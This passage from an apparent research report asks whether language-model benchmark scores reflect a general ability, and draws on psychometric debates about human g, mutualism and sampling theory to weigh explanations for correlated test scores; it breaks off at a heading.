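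Later models are better at these tasks partly because developers have learned to build better models, so subtracting the trend can remove real ability, as subtracting scale can.

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods by release date and repeated the analysis within each, so that he compared only models released at about the same time. He left out GPQA Diamond so that more models had complete scores.

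| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer reads the decline from 92% as a sign of growing specialization. In his account, developers all trained larger models on more text in 2023, then diverged as some turned to long chains of reasoning, tools and code.

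The last period can't support this reading by itself, because it has only four models. A single correlation of 0.43 across four models has a 95% interval from about −0.91 to 0.98. Krakauer checked his results with parallel analysis, using 10,000 tables made by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component's share was at least 64% in 5% of the shuffled tables. Four models would produce such a share by chance more often. Krakauer did not apply the check to the last period, because four models and four benchmarks leave no degrees of freedom, and he calls that period's result descriptive.

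The two middle periods are better evidence. In both, the first component is far larger than chance would produce, so benchmarks correlate even among models released within six months of each other. Release date therefore can't fully explain the correlations, although model size still might. But the check tests only whether a general factor exists in each period, not whether it weakened between periods.

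A weaker general factor would not necessarily mean that models had specialized. The second period lasts 13 months and the third only six, so models in the third had less time to diverge in overall performance, and a narrower range of performance lowers correlations even without specialization. If four benchmarks correlate at 0.90 because of one general factor, halving the factor's standard deviation lowers the correlation to 0.69 and the first component's share from 92% to 77%, slightly below the 80% that Krakauer found. Nearly solved benchmarks have a similar effect, because the best models all score close to the maximum. Krakauer notes that such benchmarks lose the variance that factor analysis needs.

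When he added models in order of release and kept the older ones, the first component never fell below 90% on the same four benchmarks. The older, weaker models kept the range wide. The "rise and fall" of the general factor therefore depends heavily on which models are compared, and Krakauer's data are too sparse to show whether the fall comes from specialization or from a narrower range.

### Shared ancestry

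Fine-tuned variants of one base model inherit its size, its architecture and what it learned in pretraining. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and finds that the trees vary widely in size and structure.

The loss of precision that Hardy and colleagues warn of can be large. Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 models, 50 from each of 20 base models, and half the variance in scores is between base models. The 1,000 scores then estimate the average only about as precisely as scores from 39 independent models would, since 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 39. Estimates of correlations lose precision for the same reason.

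Models with shared ancestry can produce very similar results. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined variants made with QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The variants' results correlated at about 0.90 with one another and with those of the base model. Other fine-tuning recipes gave lower correlations, with medians from 0.52 to 0.81.

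Models can also be related through their data. *TokenPrint* (2026) traces a model's origin by scoring how similar pairs of models are, after correcting for shared vocabulary. The average score was 0.166 for unrelated models, 0.276 for models of the same lineage and 0.332 for three fine-tuned models and their bases. It was highest, at 0.349, for models trained on identical data. Grouping models by base model therefore won't remove all dependence between them, because separate base models may have learned from much of the same text.

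Looking only at variants of one base model removes the correlation that comes from mixing weak and strong bases. Jin and colleagues did this for the eight most common base models on the six-benchmark Hugging Face leaderboard. The first component accounted for 63% of the variance for Qwen2.5-14B variants, 91% for Gemma-2-9B variants, and between 66% and 87% for variants of the other six. For the whole leaderboard, it was 76%.

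All variants of a base model share its size and pretraining, so a large first component among them must come from differences in what happened after pretraining. Bad fine-tuning can lower a model's scores across benchmarks, so part of the component may reflect how badly fine-tuning damaged each model rather than how much it raised a general ability. Jin and colleagues report that some variants score worse than their base model, and that scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro varied much less when these variants were removed. A large first component may also not be general, since one or two benchmarks could account for most of its variance.

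### Do different base models have the same components?

Even if every family has a large first component, the pattern behind it may differ between families. For each of the eight base models, Jin and colleagues took the first three components, which define a three-dimensional subspace of the six-dimensional space of benchmark scores. This subspace contains the main ways in which the model's variants differ. The researchers measured the distance between these subspaces, with 0 meaning identical.

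Five base models had nearly the same subspace, with no two more than 0.03 apart: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The other three were clearly separate from this group. Gemma-2-9B was 0.23 to 0.27 away, Mistral-7B 0.31 to 0.36 and Qwen2.5-0.5B 0.28 to 0.33. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B were only 0.05 apart.

The groups do not match the companies that made the models. In a larger comparison of 20 base models, Qwen2-1.5B was only 0.04 from Mistral-7B but 0.32 from the larger Qwen2-7B. Size does not fully explain the groups either, because the smaller Qwen2.5-3B matched Qwen2-7B almost exactly. One possible cause is that variants of a weak base model all score near the bottom of a hard benchmark. That benchmark then contributes almost no variance, which turns the subspace away from it.

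Two families can also share a three-dimensional subspace even if the largest component points in a different direction within each. Jin and colleagues treat a shared subspace as necessary but not sufficient for their causal graph.

Pooling base models can hide these differences. The researchers also grouped models by parameter count and amount of training data, and three of the four groups had similar subspaces. But the subspaces of individual base models within those groups were often far apart, and the groups looked alike only because each was a mixture of base models.

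The differences affect how well missing benchmark scores can be estimated. Jin and colleagues hid half of the scores on three of the six benchmarks for the 332 models descended from Qwen2.5-14B, then estimated the hidden scores. They tried all 20 ways of choosing the three benchmarks. In 19 of them, using only those 332 models gave a smaller error than using the whole leaderboard of 4,576. In one case the typical error fell from 12.4 to 7.0 points.

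There was a similar break between models uploaded in 2022–2023 and those uploaded in 2024–2025. The subspaces for 2022 and 2023 were 0.04 apart, and those for 2024 and 2025 were practically identical, but the distance between the earlier and later pairs was 0.26 to 0.34. Developers may have changed how they train models, or different base models may have become popular. The age of the base model can't fully explain the break, because Llama-2-70B, from 2023, is close to the Llama-3 and Qwen group, while Gemma-2-9B, from 2024, is not.

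### Training on benchmark-like tasks

Jin and colleagues connect the break between 2023 and 2024 to a change described in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024). Training on the test task means training a model with knowledge of the kind of task a benchmark contains, for example by adding instruction data or question-and-answer templates to the pretraining text. It differs from training on the test questions themselves, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard it as cheating. But it can raise scores on several benchmarks at once and so make them correlate.

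Researchers compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models. To allow for ancestry, they treated each model family as one group when calculating the uncertainty of these gaps.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the gap between them became small and statistically insignificant. This suggests the newer models had been ahead mainly because they had already been trained on tasks of this kind.

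A further experiment supports that explanation. Using only the older models, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data. The copies outperformed the originals by about as much as newer models had outperformed older ones. After both groups received the same additional fine-tuning, the gap disappeared again.

The newer models seem to have learned a test format, among other things. On ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common-sense questions), they had no clear advantage under the usual scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. When the researchers rewrote the questions in the multiple-choice style of MMLU, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. The questions tested the same knowledge, so the format must have made the difference.

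This matters for factor analysis because many batteries rely on one format. All 19 subtasks that Kearns used are multiple-choice, and so are the nine MMLU tests in Ilić and Gignac's battery. If only some models have practised multiple-choice questions, those models will score higher on all these tests, and the resulting factor will look general within the battery. Skill with a question format is a real capability, but a much narrower one than a general factor suggests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not run a factor analysis, so the size of this effect on the general factor is unknown. An analyst could measure it by giving every model the same task training and then recalculating the correlations.

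Such training can explain the effect of release date better than the effect of scale. After equal fine-tuning, scores still rose with pretraining compute, and more smoothly than before. Among base models, compute and the split at November 2023 explained more than 90% of the variance in both MMLU and GSM8K scores in every fit. In Kearns's much larger sample, which includes many fine-tuned variants, parameter count never explained more than 52% of the variance in a subtask. How much scale contributes to a general factor therefore depends on whether the sample consists of base models or their descendants.

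## What did research on human intelligence establish about a general factor?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have established that a general factor, *g*, appears in almost any varied battery of tests, and that different batteries yield nearly the same one. After more than a century of argument, they still disagree about whether *g* is a single cause inside a person. Schooling, practice and changes between generations all raise test scores, but in patterns that a rise in *g* alone can't explain.

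### Spearman's single factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared children's school results and reputed cleverness with tests of their senses, such as how small a difference in pitch they could hear. At a boys' preparatory school, he found these correlations:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
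|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

The values almost always decrease from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy, a ranking of subjects by how much they depend on a common factor. A single factor would produce this pattern, because a subject that depends more on the factor would correlate more strongly with every other subject.

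The correlations pass the equal-products test from Revelle's example reasonably well. The two products are close for French, English, mathematics and music (0.67 × 0.51 = 0.34 and 0.57 × 0.64 = 0.36). They differ more for classics, French, pitch and music (0.83 × 0.40 = 0.33 and 0.63 × 0.65 = 0.41), but with at most 33 boys, chance could easily explain the difference.

Spearman also corrected for measurement error. Among 24 village children, ratings of intelligence correlated with sensory tests at only 0.38 on average. But the ratings correlated with one another at only 0.55, and the sensory tests with one another at 0.25, so neither was very reliable. Dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 gives a corrected correlation of about 1. Spearman concluded that what the ratings had in common was the same as what the sensory tests had in common. A sample of 24 children is too small to support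 such an exact claim. Spearman also acknowledged that experiments on students at Columbia University had found no appreciable correlation of this kind.

Spearman's own data also contained an exception. What two Latin exercises had in common overlapped only 74% with what two French exercises had in common, even after the correction. The other 26% was specific to the language. He thought such exceptions occurred only when tasks were very similar. He also left open what the general factor was, describing it as "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

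### Thurstone's primary abilities and Carroll's three levels

Later researchers found many more such exceptions. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave 56 tests to 240 students and rotated the factors so that each test loaded heavily on only a few of them. He described seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability and memory, with no general factor above them.

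Thurstone found no general factor largely because of how he rotated the factors. His method spread the shared variance over several uncorrelated factors, which left none for a general one. When he later allowed the factors to correlate, they correlated positively, and a general factor reappeared one level above them.

John Carroll combined the two views in 1993, after reanalyzing more than 460 data sets. His statistical hierarchy has three levels, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, about eight broad ones in the middle, and *g* at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which is skill at unfamiliar problems, and crystallized ability, which is acquired knowledge.

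### Higher-order and bifactor models

Researchers commonly connect *g* to the tests in one of two ways. In a higher-order model, *g* acts on the broad abilities, which act on the tests. Suppose fluid reasoning loads 0.8 on *g*. The part of reasoning unrelated to *g* has a standard deviation of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A number-series test that loads 0.9 on reasoning has an indirect loading of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on *g* and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 on the part specific to reasoning. For a puzzle test that loads 0.5 on reasoning, the loadings are 0.40 and 0.30. The ratio is 4 to 3 for both tests because *g* affects them only through reasoning.

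A bifactor model removes that restriction. *g* and an uncorrelated reasoning factor both act on the tests directly, so the number series could load 0.72 on *g* and 0.10 on reasoning, while the puzzle loads 0.40 and 0.60. The higher-order model is a special case of the bifactor model, so the bifactor model reproduces any set of correlations at least as well. Analysts penalize it for its additional loadings, but it can still score better by fitting small disturbances, such as a similarity between two tests that has little to do with either *g* or reasoning.

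Minor decisions can change how such models rank. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, analysed ten tests taken by 1,091 Scots at about age 70. They compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes additional parameters and is lower for better models. A bifactor model with four narrower factors had an AIC 394 points lower than their baseline one-factor model. They then returned to one factor and let the residuals (the parts of the scores the factor doesn't explain) correlate for five pairs of tests. This model's AIC was 58 points lower than the bifactor model's. Four of the five pairs had obviously similar content.

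The two models imply different things about causes. If *g* rose while someone's fluid reasoning was held fixed, their scores on reasoning tests would stay the same under the higher-order model but rise under the bifactor model. The data that the models are fitted to include no such intervention, so a better fit is weak evidence about which model is causally correct.

### The same factor from different batteries

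John Horn, a critic of *g*, accepted broad abilities but regarded the general factor as a mixture of them that would change with the tests in the battery. Carroll conceded that a general factor's character depends partly on its components.

Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, tested this objection with 436 adults, most of them twins raised apart or those twins' relatives and spouses. The participants took 42 tests from three batteries that different groups had developed. One battery emphasized verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning, another emphasized visual patterns, and the third was the Wechsler scale. The researchers used higher-order models to extract a general factor from each battery separately. The three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00, and replacing them with a single *g* did not make the model's fit significantly worse. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated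 the result with five batteries.

This is stronger evidence than earlier findings that *g* hardly depends on the method of factor analysis, because the batteries had no tests in common. The earlier findings compared different weighted sums of the same tests, and such sums must correlate almost perfectly if there are enough tests and all the correlations and weights are positive.

The result refutes the idea that *g* is an arbitrary product of the tests a psychologist chooses, at least when the batteries are broad. It doesn't show that *g* is a single thing. If *g* were only an average of many abilities, two broad batteries would still sample much the same abilities and produce much the same average. This is why the finding also fits Godfrey Thomson's old theory that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes.

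Johnson and colleagues also estimate that *g* accounts for perhaps only half of the variation in mental ability. When they removed the broad abilities and kept only a general factor for each battery, the model fit the data much worse, with an error index of 0.104 instead of 0.069 (lower is better).

The loadings also don't show what *g* consists of. Kaufman (2012) analyzed two American samples of 2,520 and 4,969 children and adolescents. As *More than just 1 g* points out, fluid reasoning was the broad ability closest to *g* in both, but the individual tests with the highest loadings measured crystallized ability. Similarly, in Johnson and colleagues' data, the three vocabulary tests load 0.81 or 0.82 on *g*, while Raven's matrices, a test of visual reasoning that many psychologists regard as the best measure of *g*, loads 0.67. An analyst could conclude that *g* is mainly reasoning or mainly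 knowledge, depending on whether they look at broad abilities or individual tests.

### Does education raise *g* or specific skills?

A more direct way to study causes is to find something that raises test scores and see which ones it raises. As in VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test, a cause that works only through *g* should raise each score in proportion to that score's loading on *g*.

Education is a good candidate. Ritchie and colleagues describe a reform in Norway that raised compulsory schooling from seven to nine years, at different times in different areas. A comparison of over 100,000 men from those areas gave an estimated gain of 3.7 IQ points for each additional year of school. Across 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people, the gain is between 1 and 5 points a year. But an IQ score combines many tests, so a higher IQ doesn't necessarily mean a higher *g*.

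Ritchie and colleagues used their Scottish sample to separate the two. Most participants had taken an intelligence test at age 11, before their schooling began to differ much in length. The researchers adjusted for that score and compared three models of how years of education affected scores on the ten tests at age 70.

| Model | What education affects | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| A | *g* only | 53,515 |
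| B | *g* and two individual tests | 53,506 |
| C | Seven individual tests, but not *g* | 53,496 |

Model C fit the data best. In that model, education had its largest effect on remembering stories, where one standard deviation more education was associated with a score 0.15 standard deviations higher. It had no detectable effect on three tests that involved holding a sequence in mind, such as repeating digits backwards. The researchers concluded that education improves specific skills and not *g*.

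The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. In these data, an effect on *g* is indistinguishable from a set of direct effects proportional to the loadings. A model with direct paths from education to all ten tests therefore fits exactly as well as a model with a path to *g* and direct paths to nine of them. The data are evidence against a gain proportional to the loadings. If education did raise *g*, it must also have directly lowered scores on the three sequence tests by about enough to cancel the gain, which is possible but would be a coincidence.

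The margin also depends on how the researchers adjusted for early ability. In the main analysis, they let the age-11 score affect the later tests only through *g*. When they instead adjusted each later test separately, Model C still beat Model A by 14 points. But Model B, in which education raises both *g* and some specific skills, then did almost as well as Model C, trailing it by less than 2 points.

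The direct effects may also not be causal. Participants took only one test at age 11, so the researchers couldn't adjust for each child's early memory or verbal skill. Children who remembered stories well may have stayed in school longer. The later tests also came more than 50 years after most participants left school, and a general benefit could have faded by then. In the larger collection of 42 data sets, education improved every broad category of ability studied. This could reflect a rise in *g*, or schools could be teaching many skills at once.

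### Measurement invariance and the Flynn effect

Average intelligence test scores rose substantially during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. If later generations had more *g*, the same question about proportions would apply to these gains.

Psychologists study it using measurement invariance. A factor model predicts a person's score on each test as an intercept plus a loading times the factor. A battery of tests is invariant across two generations if the intercepts and loadings are the same in both. Two people with the same *g* then have the same expected score on every test, regardless of which generation they belong to.

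Suppose two tests load 0.8 and 0.6 on *g*, and a later generation scores 0.40 standard deviations higher on the first and 0.30 higher on the second. A rise of 0.5 in *g* accounts for both gains. If the second gain is 0.70 instead, the same rise leaves 0.40 of it unexplained, and people in the later generation score higher on that test than people in the earlier one with the same *g*. The correlations within each generation could be identical in both cases, so comparing only the loadings would miss the difference.

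Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this test to five data sets and rejected invariance. Three of the data sets were Dutch, including adults' scores on the Wechsler scale from 1967 to 1999, and two came from earlier studies by other researchers. Scores on some subtests, but not all, had shifted by the same amount at every level of ability, as in the second case above.

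Part of the rise in scores therefore comes from something other than the factors the tests are meant to measure. *g* may still have risen somewhat, since some subtests did not shift. Beaujean (2014) points out that comparing average scores from different years assumes that the test still measures the same thing in the same way, which is open to question.

Later generations may have become more used to abstract problems. On two tests of letter and word patterns, people born about 20 years later handled more abstract relationships than people of the same age and overall ability in the earlier group. Invariance does hold in some data, including scores on one reasoning test from four German-speaking groups between 2001 and 2024. But we can't tell from a gain on one test whether *g* rose, because there are no other tests to compare it with.

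### Working-memory training

Training experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who gets the training. Many have targeted working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, as in mental arithmetic. Working memory correlates strongly with reasoning, so some psychologists expected that improving it would improve intelligence in general.

Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Each comparison included a control group and tests before and after training. They found that training reliably improved performance on other working-memory tasks but did not convincingly improve verbal or nonverbal ability, reading or arithmetic.

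Two earlier meta-analyses, one of them of older adults, had found small to medium gains in fluid intelligence after training. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence*, Melby-Lervåg and Hulme objected that these analyses left out eligible studies and ignored differences between the groups before training. They also objected that the analyses did not properly separate passive control groups, which only take the tests, from active ones, which also do some other training. Studies tend to find gains in intelligence when the control group is passive but not when it is active, which suggests that motivation or expectations explain much of the benefit.

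In *Training Working Memory for Two Years*, a long course of training improved participants' working memory but did not significantly improve either fluid or crystallized intelligence as a latent factor. Changes on the individual crystallized tests ranged from −0.33 to 0.21 standard deviations, while the crystallized factor changed by −0.10, well within chance. A researcher who had used only the test with the largest gain might have reported that the training raised intelligence.

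These experiments are evidence against the claim that working memory affects general intelligence (*g*), but only if training increased working-memory capacity. Participants may instead have learned tactics, such as grouping digits, that help with similar tasks but little else. The experiments also don't rule out that *g* affects working memory, because raising working-memory scores by practice would then leave *g* unchanged.

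### Differences between people and processes within a person

Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2003 that *g* can be a cause only in a limited sense, because it describes how people differ from one another. On their account, differences in *g* between people may cause differences in their scores, but it doesn't follow that *g* does anything inside one person.

Someone asked to continue the series 2, 6, 18, 54 might read the numbers, try adding, notice that each number is three times the last and work out 162. A full account of these steps would mention perception, memory and trying different rules. It would not need to mention the person's position on *g*, which is a ranking against other people.

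No one has shown that a change in *g* within one person has the same effect as a difference in *g* between two people. This does hold for height, since a person who stands on a box can reach the same shelf as a taller person. With *g*, people might need different changes to score higher, since one may fail a puzzle because of poor memory and another because of trouble rotating shapes mentally.

Weinberger (2015) objected that a latent variable can't be a cause unless it is a cause within individuals. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, defended the distinction but granted that the objection shows how strong these models' assumptions are. If Weinberger is right, calling *g* a cause requires evidence about individuals.

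A factor model that fits the differences between people well provides little evidence about how abilities are structured within each person. In simulations where each person's abilities had a different structure, with one factor for some people, two for others and so on, a model with only one or two factors still fitted the differences between people very well. Evidence from real people is rarer because it requires testing the same person many times. In 2020, Florian Schmiedek and colleagues reported results from 101 young adults who did nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days. The way scores rose and fell together differed from person to person, and the general factor was much weaker within people than between them. A causal *g* could still exist, because a stable ability might hardly change over a few months and the daily fluctuations could reflect sleep or mood instead.

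### The case for a causal *g*

Defenders of a causal *g* can combine three findings. All the tests correlate positively, broad batteries with different content yield the same factor, and differences in *g* persist into old age. In Ritchie and colleagues' three models, intelligence at age 11 explained between 48% and 55% of the variance in *g* at about age 70. A single biological property of the brain could explain all three findings. Johnson and colleagues mention the proposal that people differ in neural plasticity, or how readily their brains adapt to experience.

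Genetic evidence also supports a general factor. According to Haworth (2009), dozens of family, twin and adoption studies have found that *g* is substantially heritable in the normal range of ability. Twin studies can also test whether different abilities share genetic influences. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If one twin's vocabulary predicts the other's reasoning better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, some of the same genetic differences probably affect both abilities. Such a shared genetic cause would be hard to dismiss as an effect of schooling or test practice.

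Defenders of *g* can even cite the failed attempts to raise it as support, because if *g* is a basic property of the brain, we would not expect lessons and memory exercises to change it. Spearman concluded in 1927 that education mainly affects specific abilities and normally has little effect on *g*.

Critics can accept most of this evidence without accepting a single cause. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, and a mixture of heritable abilities is also heritable. If arithmetic and reading depended on separate mechanisms, each 50% heritable through different genes, their average would also be 50% heritable. Genes that affect both abilities would make them correlate, but those genes could be a confounder that influences two separate mechanisms rather than a general ability.

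The failed interventions are ambiguous for a similar reason. Training should improve scores on some tests and not others whether *g* is a cause that nobody can change or only a summary of other abilities. An intervention that raised scores on every test in proportion to its *g* loading, including tests unlike anything practised, would support a causal *g*. Neither education nor working-memory training has clearly done this.

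## Which explanations fit the same correlations, and what would tell them apart?

Several mechanisms could make all tests correlate. A single ability might affect every test, tests might draw on overlapping sets of many small skills, abilities might help each other develop, or one ability might contribute to the next in a causal order. All of these can produce exactly the same correlations, so factor analysis can't distinguish them. They differ in how the other scores change when training improves one ability.

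### One common cause

Suppose three tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. If a single factor causes these correlations and the tests load on it equally, each loading must be √0.5, or about 0.71. The factor then accounts for half of each test's variance, and the part specific to that test accounts for the other half.

If training raises only the specific part of test 1, scores on the other two tests don't change. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) gives the example of a thermometer and an egg in the same pan of water. The water's temperature affects both, but forcing the thermometer to show a higher number would not cook the egg.

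The common cause need not be a general ability, since a confounder such as training compute could produce the same correlations.

### Thomson's sampling theory

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916) used dice to show, in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, that the orderly pattern in Spearman's correlations could arise without a general factor. Spearman had taken the pattern as proof of one. If we repeatedly throw ten dice, add them up, then rethrow five and add up all ten again, the two totals correlate at 0.5 because they share half their dice. In general, the correlation between two totals is the number of dice they share divided by the square root of the product of the number of dice in each.

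Thomson made ten artificial tests out of 145 dice. 109 of the dice counted towards one test each and the other 36 towards two to five tests each, so no die affected all ten. One test had 20 dice and another had 21, and they shared five, which gives a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24. Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. The resulting scores passed Spearman's test for a general factor. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand boys to distinguish his correlations from those of a real general factor. He concluded that Spearman's mathematics left open whether general ability was real.

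Thomson chose these overlaps by hand. In his later sampling theory, each test instead draws on a random part of a large pool of small mental elements, which he called bonds. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, derives the expected correlation between two tests as √(p₁p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of the pool that the two tests use.

If each test uses half the pool, the expected correlation is 0.5. For example, suppose the pool has 1,000 unrelated elements of equal variance and each test uses a random 500. Two tests then share about 250 elements, and 250/500 is 0.5. In a pool this large, the correlation will usually be between 0.47 and 0.53. With only 20 elements, it could easily be 0.3 or 0.7.

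If training strengthens all 500 of test 1's elements equally, the other two tests gain half as much as test 1, because each contains about 250 of those elements.

Tredoux objects that the theory only restates Spearman's. The calculation partly supports this. The sum of all 1,000 elements correlates with each test at 500/√(500 × 1,000), or 0.71, the same as the loading on the common cause. Once we control for that sum, the tests are uncorrelated on average, so the total strength of the pool behaves exactly like a general factor. Tredoux concludes that Thomson assumed a reservoir of general ability and divided it into parts.

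The two models differ, however, in the effects of training they allow. In the example, about 125 elements contribute to tests 1 and 2 but not to test 3. Training that strengthened only these elements would improve the first two tests and leave the third unchanged, which no change in a single general factor could do. *Measuring mental capacity* similarly finds that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

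Language models have an obvious source of shared elements in their training text. Krakauer compares the two sides of this dispute to two explanations of why benchmark scores correlate. If the cause is a shared mechanism, such as the transformer architecture or the goal of predicting text, the general factor is closer to a real general ability. If the cause is that developers train on much the same internet text, the factor is closer to a statistical summary. In that case, the shared elements might be facts and small procedures that several benchmarks happen to require.

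### Mutualism

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because they help each other grow. A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, for instance, and better strategies make memory more efficient. They borrowed their equations from ecology, where similar ones describe species that benefit each other. With three abilities, the growth of the first is

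growth of x₁ = a₁x₁(K₁ + M₁₂x₂ + M₁₃x₃ − x₁) / K₁

Here x₁ is the current level of the ability, a₁ sets how fast it grows, and K₁ is the level it would reach alone. M₁₂ is the coupling from ability 2 to ability 1, or how much ability 2 supports it. Growth stops when the part in brackets is zero, so when x₁ = K₁ + M₁₂x₂ + M₁₃x₃. For all the abilities together, the solution is

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

where x and K are lists of levels and capacities, M is the table of couplings and I is a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The speed of growth drops out.

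If every coupling is 0.2, the solution for the first two abilities is

x₁ = (4K₁ + K₂ + K₃) / 3.6

x₂ = (K₁ + 4K₂ + K₃) / 3.6

If the capacities are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the variance of each ability is proportional to 4² + 1² + 1² = 18, and the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is proportional to 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9. Their correlation is 9/18 = 0.5, even though the model contains no general factor. Raising K₁ raises x₂ and x₃ a quarter as much as it raises x₁.

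Transfer can be much weaker than this without any change in the correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities and couplings of 0.05. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. But solving the equations for 16 abilities shows that raising the capacity for one ability raises each of the others only a sixth as much as that ability itself. The correlations come from many weak links, so training any one ability does little for the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore argue that mutualism is compatible with the finding that working-memory training fails to raise general intelligence.

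The researchers also tried uneven couplings. They divided the 16 abilities into four groups, with couplings of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them. Factor analysis then gave four correlated factors with a general factor above them, the same kind of statistical hierarchy that Carroll found in human tests.

Another of their simulations shows the risk of inferring a causal hierarchy from factor loadings. In one version, a single ability strongly influenced all the others, while in another, all the others strongly influenced it. That ability had the highest loading on the general factor in both versions. So a benchmark with a very high loading could measure a capability at the start of a causal order or one at the end.

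Mutualism predicts that the general factor starts weak in early life and strengthens during development. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor grew slightly stronger up to about age 10, but much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests at each age. The paper reports this as a failure to confirm mutualism, with important limitations. Researchers could run a similar test on language models using checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training. If mutualism is right, the correlations should be weak at early checkpoints and grow later.

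### A causal order

The same correlations can also come from influences that run in only one direction. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be three capabilities, each with a variance of 1, where

z₂ = 0.5z₁ + noise

z₃ = z₁/3 + z₂/3 + noise

The noise terms are unrelated to each other and to z₁. Their variances are 0.75 for z₂ and 0.67 for z₃, so z₂ and z₃ each have a total variance of 1. The correlation is 0.5 between z₁ and z₂, 1/3 + 0.5/3 = 0.5 between z₁ and z₃, and 0.5/3 + 1/3 = 0.5 between z₂ and z₃.

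Raising z₁ by one unit raises z₂ by 1/2. It also raises z₃ by 1/2, of which 1/3 is direct and 1/6 comes through z₂. Raising z₂ by one unit raises z₃ by 1/3 and does not change z₁. Raising z₃ changes neither z₁ nor z₂.

If three capabilities all correlate with each other at 0.5, we could put them in any of six causal orders without changing the correlations. Adding benchmarks doesn't necessarily show which order is right. For example, a fourth capability equal to a quarter of the sum of the other three, plus noise, would also correlate with each of them at 0.5.

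This model is closely related to mutualism. In both, each capability is the sum of its own source of variation (K) and contributions from other capabilities (Mx), so x = K + Mx. A causal order is the special case in which the capabilities can be arranged so that each one contributes only to later ones.

### Can more statistics separate them?

Some common methods can't distinguish the mechanisms in the three-test example. Controlling for test 3 lowers the correlation between tests 1 and 2 from 0.5 to 0.33 under every mechanism. The eigenvalues are also the same, because they depend only on the correlations.

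Network models, which link tests directly to one another, have the same limitation. *Network Psychometrics* notes that some network models and common-cause models fit a data set equally well, and that telling them apart takes experiments or something close to them. *Three representations of the Ising model* (2016) proves an equivalence of this kind for variables with two values, such as right and wrong answers. The same data could come from a common cause, from variables that affect each other, or from selection, where the sample includes only certain combinations of results. Selection is plausible on a leaderboard because developers choose which models to submit.

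Another problem is that a latent variable missing from the analysis can produce an arrow in an estimated causal graph where there is no direct effect, as *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data* (2016) warns. Even a correct pattern may be ambiguous. *Generalized Network Psychometrics* (2016) notes that when two variables are uncorrelated once a third is held constant, the third could be a common cause of the other two or a step in a causal path between them. If mathematics and code are uncorrelated among models with the same reading score, for example, reading could play either role.

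Correlations can still rule out particular versions of a mechanism. In a simple chain of four capabilities, where each is half the previous one plus noise, neighbours correlate at 0.5, capabilities two steps apart at 0.25 and the two ends at 0.125. These correlations fail the equal-products test for a single factor, because multiplying those for the first and last neighbouring pairs gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while multiplying those for the two pairs two steps apart gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Van der Maas and colleagues note that mutualism with couplings arranged in a circle is not equivalent to any factor model. However, supporters of a causal order or mutualism can usually add or adjust links until the correlations fit.

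### What happens when one test score rises

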